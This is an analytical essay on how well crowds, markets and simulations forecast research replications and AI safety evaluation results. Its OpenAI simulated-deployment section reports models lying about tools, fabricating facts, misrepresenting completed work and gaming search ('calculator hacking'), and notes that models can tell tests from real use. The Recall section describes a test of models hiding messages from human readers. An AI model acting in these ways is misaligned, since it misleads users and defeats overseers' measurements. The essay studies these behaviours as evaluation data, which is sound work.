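A crowd that agrees with an official result may have foreseen it or just repeated what the evaluator had already hinted in public. A market price of 90% the day before OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity would have been accurate, but anyone who had read the company's August statement that it couldn't rule out that rating could have given a similar number.

To check for this, the organiser can build a forecast from public information alone, such as the previous model's score and the evaluator's own statements. A crowd that doesn't beat this forecast has added nothing to it. For example, Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reported in June 2026 that Polymarket gave a 34% chance of 2026 being the hottest year on record and Kalshi 32%. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's projections gave 28%. The traders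 may have reached their estimates independently or read projections like his.

Agreement with an evaluator can't show that a crowd measures safety better than the evaluator does. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models and misjudges ten. A crowd that knew exactly which models were safe would agree with the evaluator on 90 of them, while a crowd that knew only the evaluator's habits, and could predict its mistakes, might agree on all 100. To show that the crowd is the better judge, a study would have to compare both with a third source of evidence, such as a much larger repeat of the test or the models' records after release.

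### Betting on whether studies replicate

The closest large body of evidence comes from psychology and economics, where researchers have bet on whether published findings would replicate. In a replication, a new team repeats an experiment with new participants, following a plan written beforehand. Most projects count a replication as successful if the effect goes in the same direction as before and has a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a result at least that strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.

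In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues ran markets on 44 psychology studies that a larger project was replicating. They gave each participant $100 to trade with and didn't let people bet on replications they were running themselves. One set of markets ran for two weeks in 2012 and another for two weeks in 2014, with an average of 27 traders per market. Before trading, participants also completed a survey in which they estimated the probability that each study would replicate.

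The replication teams finished 41 of the 44 studies in time, and 16 findings replicated. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction that a finding would replicate, the market was correct for 29 of the 41, or 71%. With the three unfinished studies included, its accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 73%. The average survey forecast was correct for 23 of 40, or 58%.

Dreber and colleagues showed that the market's 71% accuracy was significantly better than 50%. But 25 of the findings failed to replicate, so always predicting failure would have been right 61% of the time. The market got only four more studies right than that, and a method with a true accuracy of 61% would do at least as well about one time in eight. Nobody knew the failure rate when the first markets opened, but this rule became much easier to use later. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) points out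 that only 25% of social psychology findings had replicated, so betting against all of them would be right 75% of the time.

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, replicated 18 economics experiments and had 97 traders bet on whether each result would replicate. Eleven did. The market and a survey each predicted 11 of the 18 outcomes correctly, the same number as predicting that every result would replicate. The average market price implied a 75% chance of replication, compared with an actual rate of 61%, although with 18 studies that gap could be due to chance.

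Markets did much better in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), a project by several of the same researchers. It covered 21 experiments, of which 13 replicated, and both the market and the survey were right about 18. Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) called the traders "very accurate", which seems fair. One reason may be that the replications had a better chance of detecting real effects, 90% even for an effect half as large as the original, so fewer real effects would have failed to replicate by chance.

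Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled these three projects with the markets on Many Labs 2, which repeated psychology experiments in many laboratories at once:

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market right | Survey right | Always giving the commoner answer | Correlation with outcome: market / survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% | 63% | 0.42 / 0.24 |
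| Economics (2016) | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% | 0.30 / 0.52 |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% | 0.84 / 0.76 |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 60% | 0.57 / 0.56 |

(The first row leaves out one study that had no survey forecasts. The 60% comes from picking the commoner answer separately for each project, which would have required hindsight.)

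The market did better than the naive rule overall, so researchers knew something about which findings would hold up. It is less clear that trading improved much on the survey, since the gap between 73% and 66% could be chance. However, the market's forecasts were closer to the outcomes, with an average error of 0.38 compared with 0.42 for the survey, and that difference was statistically significant. Prices tended to be further from 50% than the survey averages, which made their errors smaller when they were on the correct side.

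Traders were also too optimistic. The average price was 63%, while 49% of findings replicated. Low prices were therefore more reliable than high ones. Of the 31 findings priced below 50%, 28 failed, but only 47 of the 72 priced higher replicated.

Gordon and colleagues found that 65% of the eventual improvement in accuracy came in the first hour of trading and 90% within a week. Later trades mostly added noise, which is another reason to be wary of a single closing price.

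### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer projects have found similar or weaker results. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) studied classic findings in social psychology and decision making. Sixteen of the 28 replicated. The market and the survey each predicted 18 outcomes correctly, two more than a forecast that every finding would replicate. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for survey forecasts.

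The market's Brier score was 0.22 and the survey's was 0.24. Predicting 57%, the actual replication rate, for every study would have scored about 0.245, so the market improved on that baseline by only about 10%. The market's correlation was 0.08 for the 12 studies in the first round and 0.56 for the 16 in the second, though with so few studies this difference could be luck. Chandrashekar and colleagues didn't register their analysis plan in advance. They conclude that replications are much more informative than predictions about them.

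They also point out a problem with comparing the markets to the surveys. In this project and the earlier ones, people filled in the survey just before they started trading. The market may have made them take the survey more seriously, so a survey alone might do worse.

*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2025) used a market to help choose which studies to replicate. Survey forecasts had a correlation of 0.48 with the outcomes of the 26 replications. Market prices and survey forecasts were very similar, with a correlation of 0.90.

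The largest project was SCORE, funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Its market team, Replication Markets, planned to forecast whether 3,000 claims from published papers would replicate. In its invitation, *Help forecast study replication in this social science*, the team offered over $100,000 in prizes and said it thought it could beat 80% accuracy. A separate team, repliCATS, had groups discuss each claim and combined their forecasts without trading.

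*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports a median accuracy of 73% for the market team (range 68% to 76%) and 68% for repliCATS (range 59% to 78%). Given one study that replicated and one that failed, each team would rank them correctly about 76% of the time.

The researchers could check these forecasts against only 37 replications, about 1% of the papers. With so few, an accuracy of 73% has a typical error of about 7 percentage points, so it isn't clear whether the market really did better than the discussion groups or fell short of 80%. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives success rates of 76% and 78%, but these are for the best-performing metric, which makes the forecasters look better, much as private testing made models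 look better on Chatbot Arena.

SCORE also shows how much an official result can depend on its definition. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, judged whether replications had succeeded using 13 methods. The success rate was 28.6% under one method and 74.8% under another. The same forecasts could therefore look too optimistic or too pessimistic depending on the method used to settle the questions.

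Automated forecasters did worse than people in SCORE. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems, including markets populated by bots, and found that they couldn't predict which claims would replicate. A later public contest had better results. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that none of the ten teams in the first round beat a Brier score of 0.25, but all 15 teams in the second round had a model that did. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%.

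### How much was already in the published papers?

Traders in the replication markets could read the original papers, including the p-values, which are a strong hint about whether a finding will replicate. Gordon and colleagues found that about 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. These rates imply about 46 findings in the first group and 57 in the second. Someone who predicted that all of the first group would replicate and all of the second would fail would have been right on 75 of the 103 findings (34 + 41), the same number as the market.

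Market prices probably contained some information beyond the p-values, since they had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, compared with 0.46 for the two p-value groups. But anyone who only wanted a yes-or-no prediction for each finding could have spent a few minutes checking the p-values in the papers instead of running a market.

A project on COVID-19 research tested this more directly by setting each market's opening price according to the study's p-value. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports that the opening prices were right 76% of the time, the final prices 69%, and survey averages 72%. The reported correlations and p-values imply only about 30 replications, so the final prices were wrong about roughly two more claims than the opening prices. There is no sign that trading improved accuracy, but the difference is too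 small to show that trading reduced it.

Forecasting seems to be harder without an earlier result. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* describes markets on 22 new hypotheses in another DARPA programme. The 39 participants had no original p-values to use, and the study found little evidence that they could predict the results. The study is small, but it suggests that forecasts for a completely new kind of safety test may be much worse than forecasts for a test already run on earlier models.

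A market on university research is a closer comparison for a panel's verdict on an AI model. Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, asked people to predict the grades of 33 British chemistry departments in a national assessment by experts. The correlation with the official scores was 0.71 for scores based on market prices, 0.80 for scores from a survey, and 0.84 for the departments' scores from the previous assessment, six years earlier. All three ranked the departments about equally well.

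The market's numerical forecasts were closer to the official scores than the survey's, partly because of its opening prices. Only 16 people took part, and nobody traded on two of the departments, so the market forecast for those two was the opening price the organisers had set. A thinly traded market on model safety could also look accurate because of its opening prices, so the organiser should score those prices separately.

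Experiments can separate private knowledge from public hints more cleanly. Almenberg, Kittlitz and Pfeiffer (2009), in *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science*, compared markets where clues were public, private, or private at first and public later. The last arrangement combined the advantages of the other two. An AI evaluator could run a similar experiment by giving unpublished test transcripts to half of a group of forecasters and checking whether they forecast better than the other half.

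### What carries over to AI evaluations

AI evaluators could easily copy some of the conditions that helped replication markets. Traders in those markets could read the replication plan before they bet, and they knew how likely the replication was to detect a real effect. An AI evaluator could likewise publish its test method, the number of cases and the scoring rule before a market opens. In the first psychology markets, the results were due within two months, which is also realistic for many model evaluations.

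The traders in the replication markets were researchers who knew the field, from graduate students to professors. AI safety also has knowledgeable researchers, but many work for developers or evaluators and would have to stay out of the market because they might know the result.

Dreber and colleagues also suggested saving money by running markets on many studies and then replicating a random selection. An AI evaluator could collect forecasts on 50 possible tests, run ten chosen at random, and refund the bets on the rest. This would also make it harder for developers to prepare a model for the ten that are run.

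Other conditions are harder to reproduce. A published experiment doesn't change while people are betting on it, although the replication teams switched to a different experiment in two of Dreber's 44 cases. Developers update their models often, so an evaluator may test a version with different safeguards from the one traders used. A study's original authors could comment on the replication plan, but a developer can refuse an evaluator access altogether.

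It is also harder to get from a price to the truth. Suppose a replication succeeds 90% of the time if a finding is true and 2.5% of the time if it is false. If the price is 55%, the probability *q* that the finding is true follows from

0.9*q* + 0.025(1 − *q*) = 0.55

which gives *q* = 60%. Dreber and colleagues used a calculation of this kind to estimate that a typical finding in their sample had a 56% chance of being true before the replication. For most AI safety tests, nobody knows how often an unsafe model would pass or a safe one would fail. A price on such a test can't be converted into a probability that the model is safe.

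The biggest obstacle may be a shortage of comparable questions. Suppose a crowd's true accuracy is 73% and a naive rule's is 60%, as in the pooled replication data. An organiser would need about 105 independent questions to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the crowd is better. Four replication projects together produced only 103. If developers released a dozen major models a year and each provided two separate questions, collecting enough would take more than four years, and the tests would probably have changed by then.

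## Crowd forecasts set against official AI risk levels and scores

The AI Digest survey is one of the few cases where a sizeable crowd forecast official AI risk levels and the outcomes are known. It had a public leaderboard and ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025.

### Who took part

Binksmith and colleagues found their 421 respondents through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. Several well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, which may have drawn their followers to the survey. According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

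On the survey's benchmark questions, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as everyone else, though one might expect a crowd like this to exaggerate how quickly AI would become dangerous.

The organisers used the median answer as the crowd's forecast. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored much higher than earlier models, while the survey was open, so the median combined answers from people with different information. Figures in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that helped run the survey, imply that 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after it. The later answers generally predicted faster progress.

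### The risk-level forecasts

Four questions asked whether OpenAI would report a higher risk level for any of its models by the end of 2025, before counting safeguards:

| Risk area | Change asked about | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Medium to High | 30% | Yes, by a disputed ruling | 0.49 |
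| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | Void | None |

The three settled questions give an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Without the CBRN question, the average improves to 0.14. If the organisers had settled that question as no, the average over all three would have been 0.12. The crowd's apparent skill therefore depends on one ruling the organisers made after the year ended. The void question on persuasion matters less, since counting it would have given an average over four questions of 0.28 if settled as yes and 0.23 if settled as no.

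None of these scores is a good measure of skill. With forecasts so close to 50%, even a crowd whose probabilities were exactly right should expect a score of about 0.23 on the three settled questions. All three questions were also about the same company in the same year, and all depended on how fast its models improved. If the crowd's errors had a correlation of 0.5, the three questions provided only as much information as one and a half independent ones. The level rose in all three cases, so someone who assumed that every level would rise would have been right every time.

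Respondents' reasons are more informative than the score. On CBRN, Epoch AI found that many respondents doubted a model could help invent a novel threat, and they seem to have been right. But a model could also reach High by helping people with basic training make a known kind of weapon, and respondents underestimated how soon that would happen.

Some respondents may also have expected OpenAI to play down its models' dangers. Epoch AI considers this a smaller part of the explanation, since the same suspicion should have lowered the cybersecurity and autonomy forecasts. Such suspicion would still make the median hard to interpret. A forecaster who sees a 60% chance that a model becomes this dangerous, and a 50% chance that OpenAI would then admit it, should answer 30%, and so should one who trusts OpenAI completely and sees a 30% chance that the model becomes this dangerous.

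The survey also closed five weeks before the best public clue appeared. In its system card for Deep Research, dated 25 February 2025, OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the High threshold soon.

### Which levels did OpenAI start from?

The organisers disagree about o1-preview's starting levels, and OpenAI's documents show that Epoch AI's table is correct. The *o1 System Card* (2024) rates o1's chemical and biological risk as "Medium (same as o1-preview)", and the scorecard shown in The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* puts cybersecurity and autonomy at Low. Binksmith and colleagues seem to have swapped the cybersecurity and CBRN levels in their post.

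The cybersecurity question was therefore a real forecast. It was still open when OpenAI released o3-mini, which the *o3-mini System Card* also rates Low in cybersecurity.

Mowshowitz objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the o1 system card's test data did not come from the version of o1 that OpenAI released. He also thought many of o1's test scores were too low to take seriously. If he is right, some of the starting levels may have been too low, and a later rise could partly reflect better testing.

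### Forecasts of benchmark scores

The same respondents did better when they forecast test scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | AI research tasks (an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55% (72% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
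| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by about 10 points on average. Predicting no change, even from o3's scores, would have missed by about 30 points. The crowd clearly knew roughly how fast progress would be. It is less clear whether the crowd could have beaten a forecast that just extended the recent trend, because nobody registered one for comparison.

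Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of those ranges did, which is almost perfect calibration. But the share varied from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified, and the hundreds of ranges were predictions of only five results.

Cybench is the benchmark most relevant to safety, since a model that can win hacking competitions might also help criminals. The crowd underestimated the best score by 20 points, partly because the survey gave the current best as 35%. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured o1 at 45%, but the organisers didn't know. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the correct starting score, they would have forecast 72%, halving their error.

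A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Some thought the tasks were very hard and didn't extrapolate the trend. Many expected developers not to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. But Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company ran from the original 40-task test. Expecting secrecy was reasonable, but it made the crowd less accurate here.

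Some of the other results are less certain than they appear in the table. The RE-Bench score comes from running Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and a stronger model might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecasting period. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI raised the final OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the crowd's error on that question. The starting FrontierMath score of 24% came from OpenAI, but Epoch AI measured the final score, and its best measurement of o3 was only about 19%.

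These are mostly tests of capability, so they show that a crowd can forecast how much better models will get at a task, but not that it can forecast whether models will deceive their users or exceed their instructions. Capabilities have risen fairly steadily, while OpenAI's failure rates can rise or fall from one model to the next.

### Experts and superforecasters

Better-qualified crowds have also been surprised by AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biology, and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on earlier questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

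| Achievement | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these were treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts would score about 0.58 and the superforecasters about 0.82, both far worse than saying 50% every time. All four outcomes follow from the same unexpectedly fast progress, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, and the superforecasters made it despite their general skill. Across all 38 questions settled so far, which also covered climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

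The tournament also compared forecasters with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The median forecast was much more accurate, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and it didn't beat the trend rule. The Institute points out that many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules. The no-change rule may do worse on questions about AI models, but extending a trend is still an easy way to forecast, and a crowd ought to beat it.

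Epoch AI says that the survey's CBRN mistake fits with a 2025 study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts predicted that the risk would rise substantially if AI models reached certain scores on tests. Nobody can check that prediction yet, and it will still be hard to check in 2029, because one year with or without an epidemic is very little evidence about whether the annual risk was 1% or 3%.

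Surveys can also go wrong when they ask people to predict each other's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Institute's three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Institute revised its first report after readers noticed an error in the framing of a question that asked for such predictions.

METR's time horizons pose a different problem, because they may become too long to measure accurately. Early in 2026, when the record was 4 hours 49 minutes, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest time horizon reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours, and about the same chance that it would be too long for METR to measure accurately. Cotra has a good track record, having come third in the AI Digest survey, but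 she says she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

Cotra warned that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately, and METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol that June supports her warning. That model alone could make her forecast look too high or much too low, depending on how METR counts cheating.

### Small polls and missing prices

All of these forecasts came from polls, so they can't show how accurate market prices would be. The closest thing to a continuously updated price for the AI Digest questions is the copies on Metaculus, where people could change their forecasts during the year but did not trade. Only eight people forecast on the cybersecurity question and six on the autonomy question. Metaculus resolved both as yes.

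On the Metaculus copy of the CBRN question, a forecast's score depends heavily on its date. In July 2025, the pooled forecast from nine people was 40%, with a middle range of 25% to 65%. By then OpenAI had published its warning about novices, but Binksmith and colleagues had said they expected to settle their version as ambiguous. A year later the forecast was 10%. If the question counts as yes, as it did in the survey, the earlier forecast scores 0.36 and the later one 0.81. The later forecasters knew more about the models but scored worse, perhaps because they were predicting how Metaculus would interpret its own rules.

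In an early snapshot of Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, three to five people had answered each benchmark question, which allows a rough comparison with the larger crowd. The small group forecast 62.3% for Cybench, almost the same as the survey's 62%, and their 77% for SWE-bench Verified was closer to the result than the survey's 88%. They were much further off on FrontierMath, where they forecast 14% and the result was 40.7%. Their average error over the four percentage benchmarks was about 18 points, compared with 10 for the survey. They had probably answered before OpenAI announced o3, so their larger error may be due more to when they answered than to the size of the group.

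Asterisk examined markets on which AI model is best, but their prices are not evidence about risk levels or failure rates. A contract on whether a developer will release a model by a certain date is more relevant because safety concerns can delay a release, though a shortage of computer chips or a rival's launch can also delay it.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

OpenAI has tested a way to forecast failure rates without asking anyone's opinion. The method in Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replays real conversations with a new model:

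1. Take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have AI graders check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
4. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

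The researchers analysed about 1.3 million real conversations from four releases, GPT-5 through GPT-5.4. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the rates cover only part of how people use these models.

The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts, which were blind but not made entirely before the release.

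Some of the results, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In the first row, OpenAI correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. The worst error, in the last row, was for "calculator hacking", which means using a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if the model had searched for something. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast. Williams and colleagues blame the error mainly on differences between their simulation and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, their largest error would have been a factor of about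 2.5.

Across three releases pooled together, the simulation's forecasts had a reported correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any method that takes this into account will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The typical error was a factor of about 1.75 for the simulation and 1.8 for the old rates.

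The formal test came to the same conclusion. It couldn't use the Brier score, which barely notices mistakes about rare events. Forecasting 1.7 calculator hacks per 100,000 replies when the truth is 35 makes the Brier score only about 0.03% worse than a perfect forecast of the rate would. The researchers used a logarithmic score instead. If *p* is the forecast rate and *k* is the actual one, the loss is

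−(*k* ln *p* + (1 − *k*) ln(1 − *p*))

where lower is better. On this measure the same mistake makes the loss about 23% worse. The simulation beat the old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was no lower (p = 0.66). An earlier analysis had looked more favourable, because someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, which made the naive rule look worse than it was. Williams and colleagues found and corrected this themselves.

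The simulation is more useful when behaviour changes. In eight of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's standard tests, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Of 13 large changes in disallowed content over three releases, the simulation predicted the direction of 12 and the standard test 7.

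In six of nine categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation also gave more accurate rates than forecasts based on the standard test. The p-value was 0.047, but the team had corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count the result as confirmation.

The simulation may do better partly because models can't easily tell it from real use. An AI detector classified about 5% of both simulated and real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of ordinary evaluation material.

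To check its forecasts, OpenAI used the same AI graders to judge the simulated replies and the real ones. If the graders overlook some kind of manipulation, it will be missing from both sets of results, and the forecast will look accurate. The study shows how well OpenAI can predict its own measurements, but people would have to read a sample of the conversations to find out how good those measurements are.

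### What a crowd would have to beat

The study didn't include human forecasters, but it sets a high standard for them. A crowd forecasting misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT should start with the previous model's rates, if OpenAI publishes them, and would need a typical error below a factor of 1.8 to add anything. For a true rate of 100 per 100,000, that means forecasts between about 56 and 180. The crowd could add the most by spotting which rates are about to change.

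Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the simulation using public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error across releases was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Using WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 64% of the time. Anyone with enough computing power can produce such a forecast, so a crowd without access to OpenAI's data should at least do better than that.

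Forecasters may have an advantage where past conversations are a poor guide. A replay of old ChatGPT conversations can't show what users will do with a feature that doesn't exist yet and, like any random sample, is likely to miss very rare disasters. But it's unclear whether forecasters can predict either well, and their record on AI help with biology isn't encouraging.

AI agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that change. To simulate agents' coding work for its own staff, OpenAI had one AI model imitate the responses of the tools that another was using. A third model, shown a real and a simulated session, picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This tested the simulation's realism, not its forecasts. The study gives predicted misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.5's coding work but doesn't compare them with what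 happened after release.

Forecasting questions about these rates should also specify the dates of measurement. OpenAI measured GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March 2026. In earlier releases, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week for a single model than between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the model during that time. A forecaster could therefore predict the new model's behaviour well and still lose because the evaluator used a different fortnight.

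## Predicting GPT-5's behaviour before its results were known

Far more people tried to predict GPT-5's behaviour in a game called Recall Predict than took part in the AI Digest survey. Recall, a cryptocurrency company that wants the public to rank and fund AI systems, launched the game on 2 August 2025, according to Product Hunt's *Recall Predict* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later. In September, Recall reported in *Model Arena* (2025) that 158,175 people had made 7.8 million predictions, or about 49 each.

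### How the game worked

Participants predicted whether GPT-5 or one of 50 existing models, such as Grok 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, would score higher on a skill. The final results cover eight skills, which makes 400 possible pairings. Nobody stated a probability or traded anything, so this was a simple forecasting poll and provides no evidence about market prices.

The public also proposed skills and wrote tests for them. In *Show HN*, Recall's co-founder, andrewxhill (2025), promised to keep the accepted tests private until GPT-5 came out, and then to publish every prompt, response and grade. Secrecy stopped OpenAI from training GPT-5 on the tests, but it also meant that most participants were forecasting the results of tests they had never seen, while anyone who had written a test knew its contents.

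Three of the tests were about safety behaviour:

| Test | What a higher score meant | Share of picks for GPT-5 by 6 August | Recall's published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical conformity | The model kept to its ethical boundaries when a user asked it to bend them | 74% | Crowd 82.1% accurate |
| Harm avoidance | The model refused to give guidance on harmful, illegal or unethical activities | 73% | Crowd 79.3% accurate |
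| Deceptive communication | The model hid messages from human readers when told to | 74% | GPT-5 scored higher in 24.4% of pairings |

(The shares are averages over the 50 opponents, calculated from Recall's *Predicted Model Performance* (2025), a snapshot of the predictions taken the day before the release.)

Recall graded the models itself and was not a formal evaluator, so its accuracy figures show only how well the crowd's predictions matched Recall's own test results. Its results post doesn't report how many prompts each test had or how much a model's score might vary by chance. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes how AI graders checked answers against OpenAI's written policies, in several languages and over conversations with many turns. OpenAI's tests have their own weaknesses, but readers can at least see what it counted as a failure.

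### Always picking GPT-5

Recall put the crowd's overall accuracy at 65.9% and concluded that people were "more right than wrong". It didn't compare this with a simple rule, such as always picking GPT-5 regardless of the skill or opponent. By Recall's own figures, GPT-5 won 65.8% of the pairings, so that rule would have been only 0.1 percentage points less accurate than the crowd.

The crowd's majority picks followed this rule. In the snapshot, GPT-5 received at least 66% of the picks against each of the 50 models on every skill.

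In Recall's *When 159,973 Humans Predicted AI's Future*, participants expected GPT-5 to win 72.4% of pairings, 6.6 points more than it did. Nearly all of this gap comes from the deception test, although the paper calls it "systematic overestimation across domains". Participants expected GPT-5 to be the more deceptive model in 72% of pairings, but it was in 24.4%. If the eight skills count equally, that 47.6-point difference accounts for about 6 of the 6.6 points, and participants overestimated GPT-5 on the other seven skills by less than one point on average.

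A slightly smarter rule would have beaten the crowd. Under this rule, the newer model does better on everything, and "better" on the deception test means less deceptive. If the eight skills again count equally, the rule would have been right in about 72% of pairings. It is easier to choose such a rule after seeing the results, but in August 2025 it would have been reasonable to guess that OpenAI would try to make its new model less deceptive.

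On deception, 45,576 users bet against the consensus and were right in 76.6% of those predictions. Recall was impressed and asked whether they were lucky or understood something about this skill. GPT-5 was the less deceptive model in 75.6% of pairings, so anyone who always predicted this would have been right about as often. The users only needed to foresee that GPT-5 would score low on the deception test.

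The users who bet against GPT-5 on deception also weren't an unusually large minority. About 26% of the deception picks in the snapshot went against GPT-5, the same share as on ethical conformity, where betting against it seems to have been a mistake. Some of these users may well have had a good reason to expect a low score, but we can't use the published figures to separate them from people who bet against GPT-5 on everything.

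Recall also reported that 35.3% of participants got every prediction right in at least one skill. This is easier than it sounds, because a typical participant made only about six predictions per skill. If GPT-5 had an independent 65.8% chance of winning each pairing, someone who always picked it would have an 8% chance of getting all six right in any one skill and a 49% chance of doing so in at least one of the eight.

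### Published rates that don't fit together

The accuracy figures for ethics and harm avoidance are too high to be the share of individual predictions that were correct. In the snapshot, GPT-5's highest share of the picks against any opponent on ethics was 77.0%, so even if it had won all 50 pairings, no more than 77.0% of the predictions could have been right. Recall reports 82.1%. On harm avoidance, the maximum was 76.5%, and Recall reports 79.3%. The more than two million predictions made after the snapshot are unlikely to explain the difference, because GPT-5's overall share of the picks fell slightly, from 73.1% to 72.4%.

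One possible explanation is that Recall counted the crowd as right whenever the majority was right. The majority always picked GPT-5, so the crowd's accuracy would then equal GPT-5's win rate, which would explain why the two overall figures, 65.9% and 65.8%, are almost identical. The 82.1% and 79.3% would then measure how well GPT-5 did on these two tests, not people's insight into AI ethics. Recall may instead have averaged over users, so that someone who made two predictions counted as much as someone who made two hundred.

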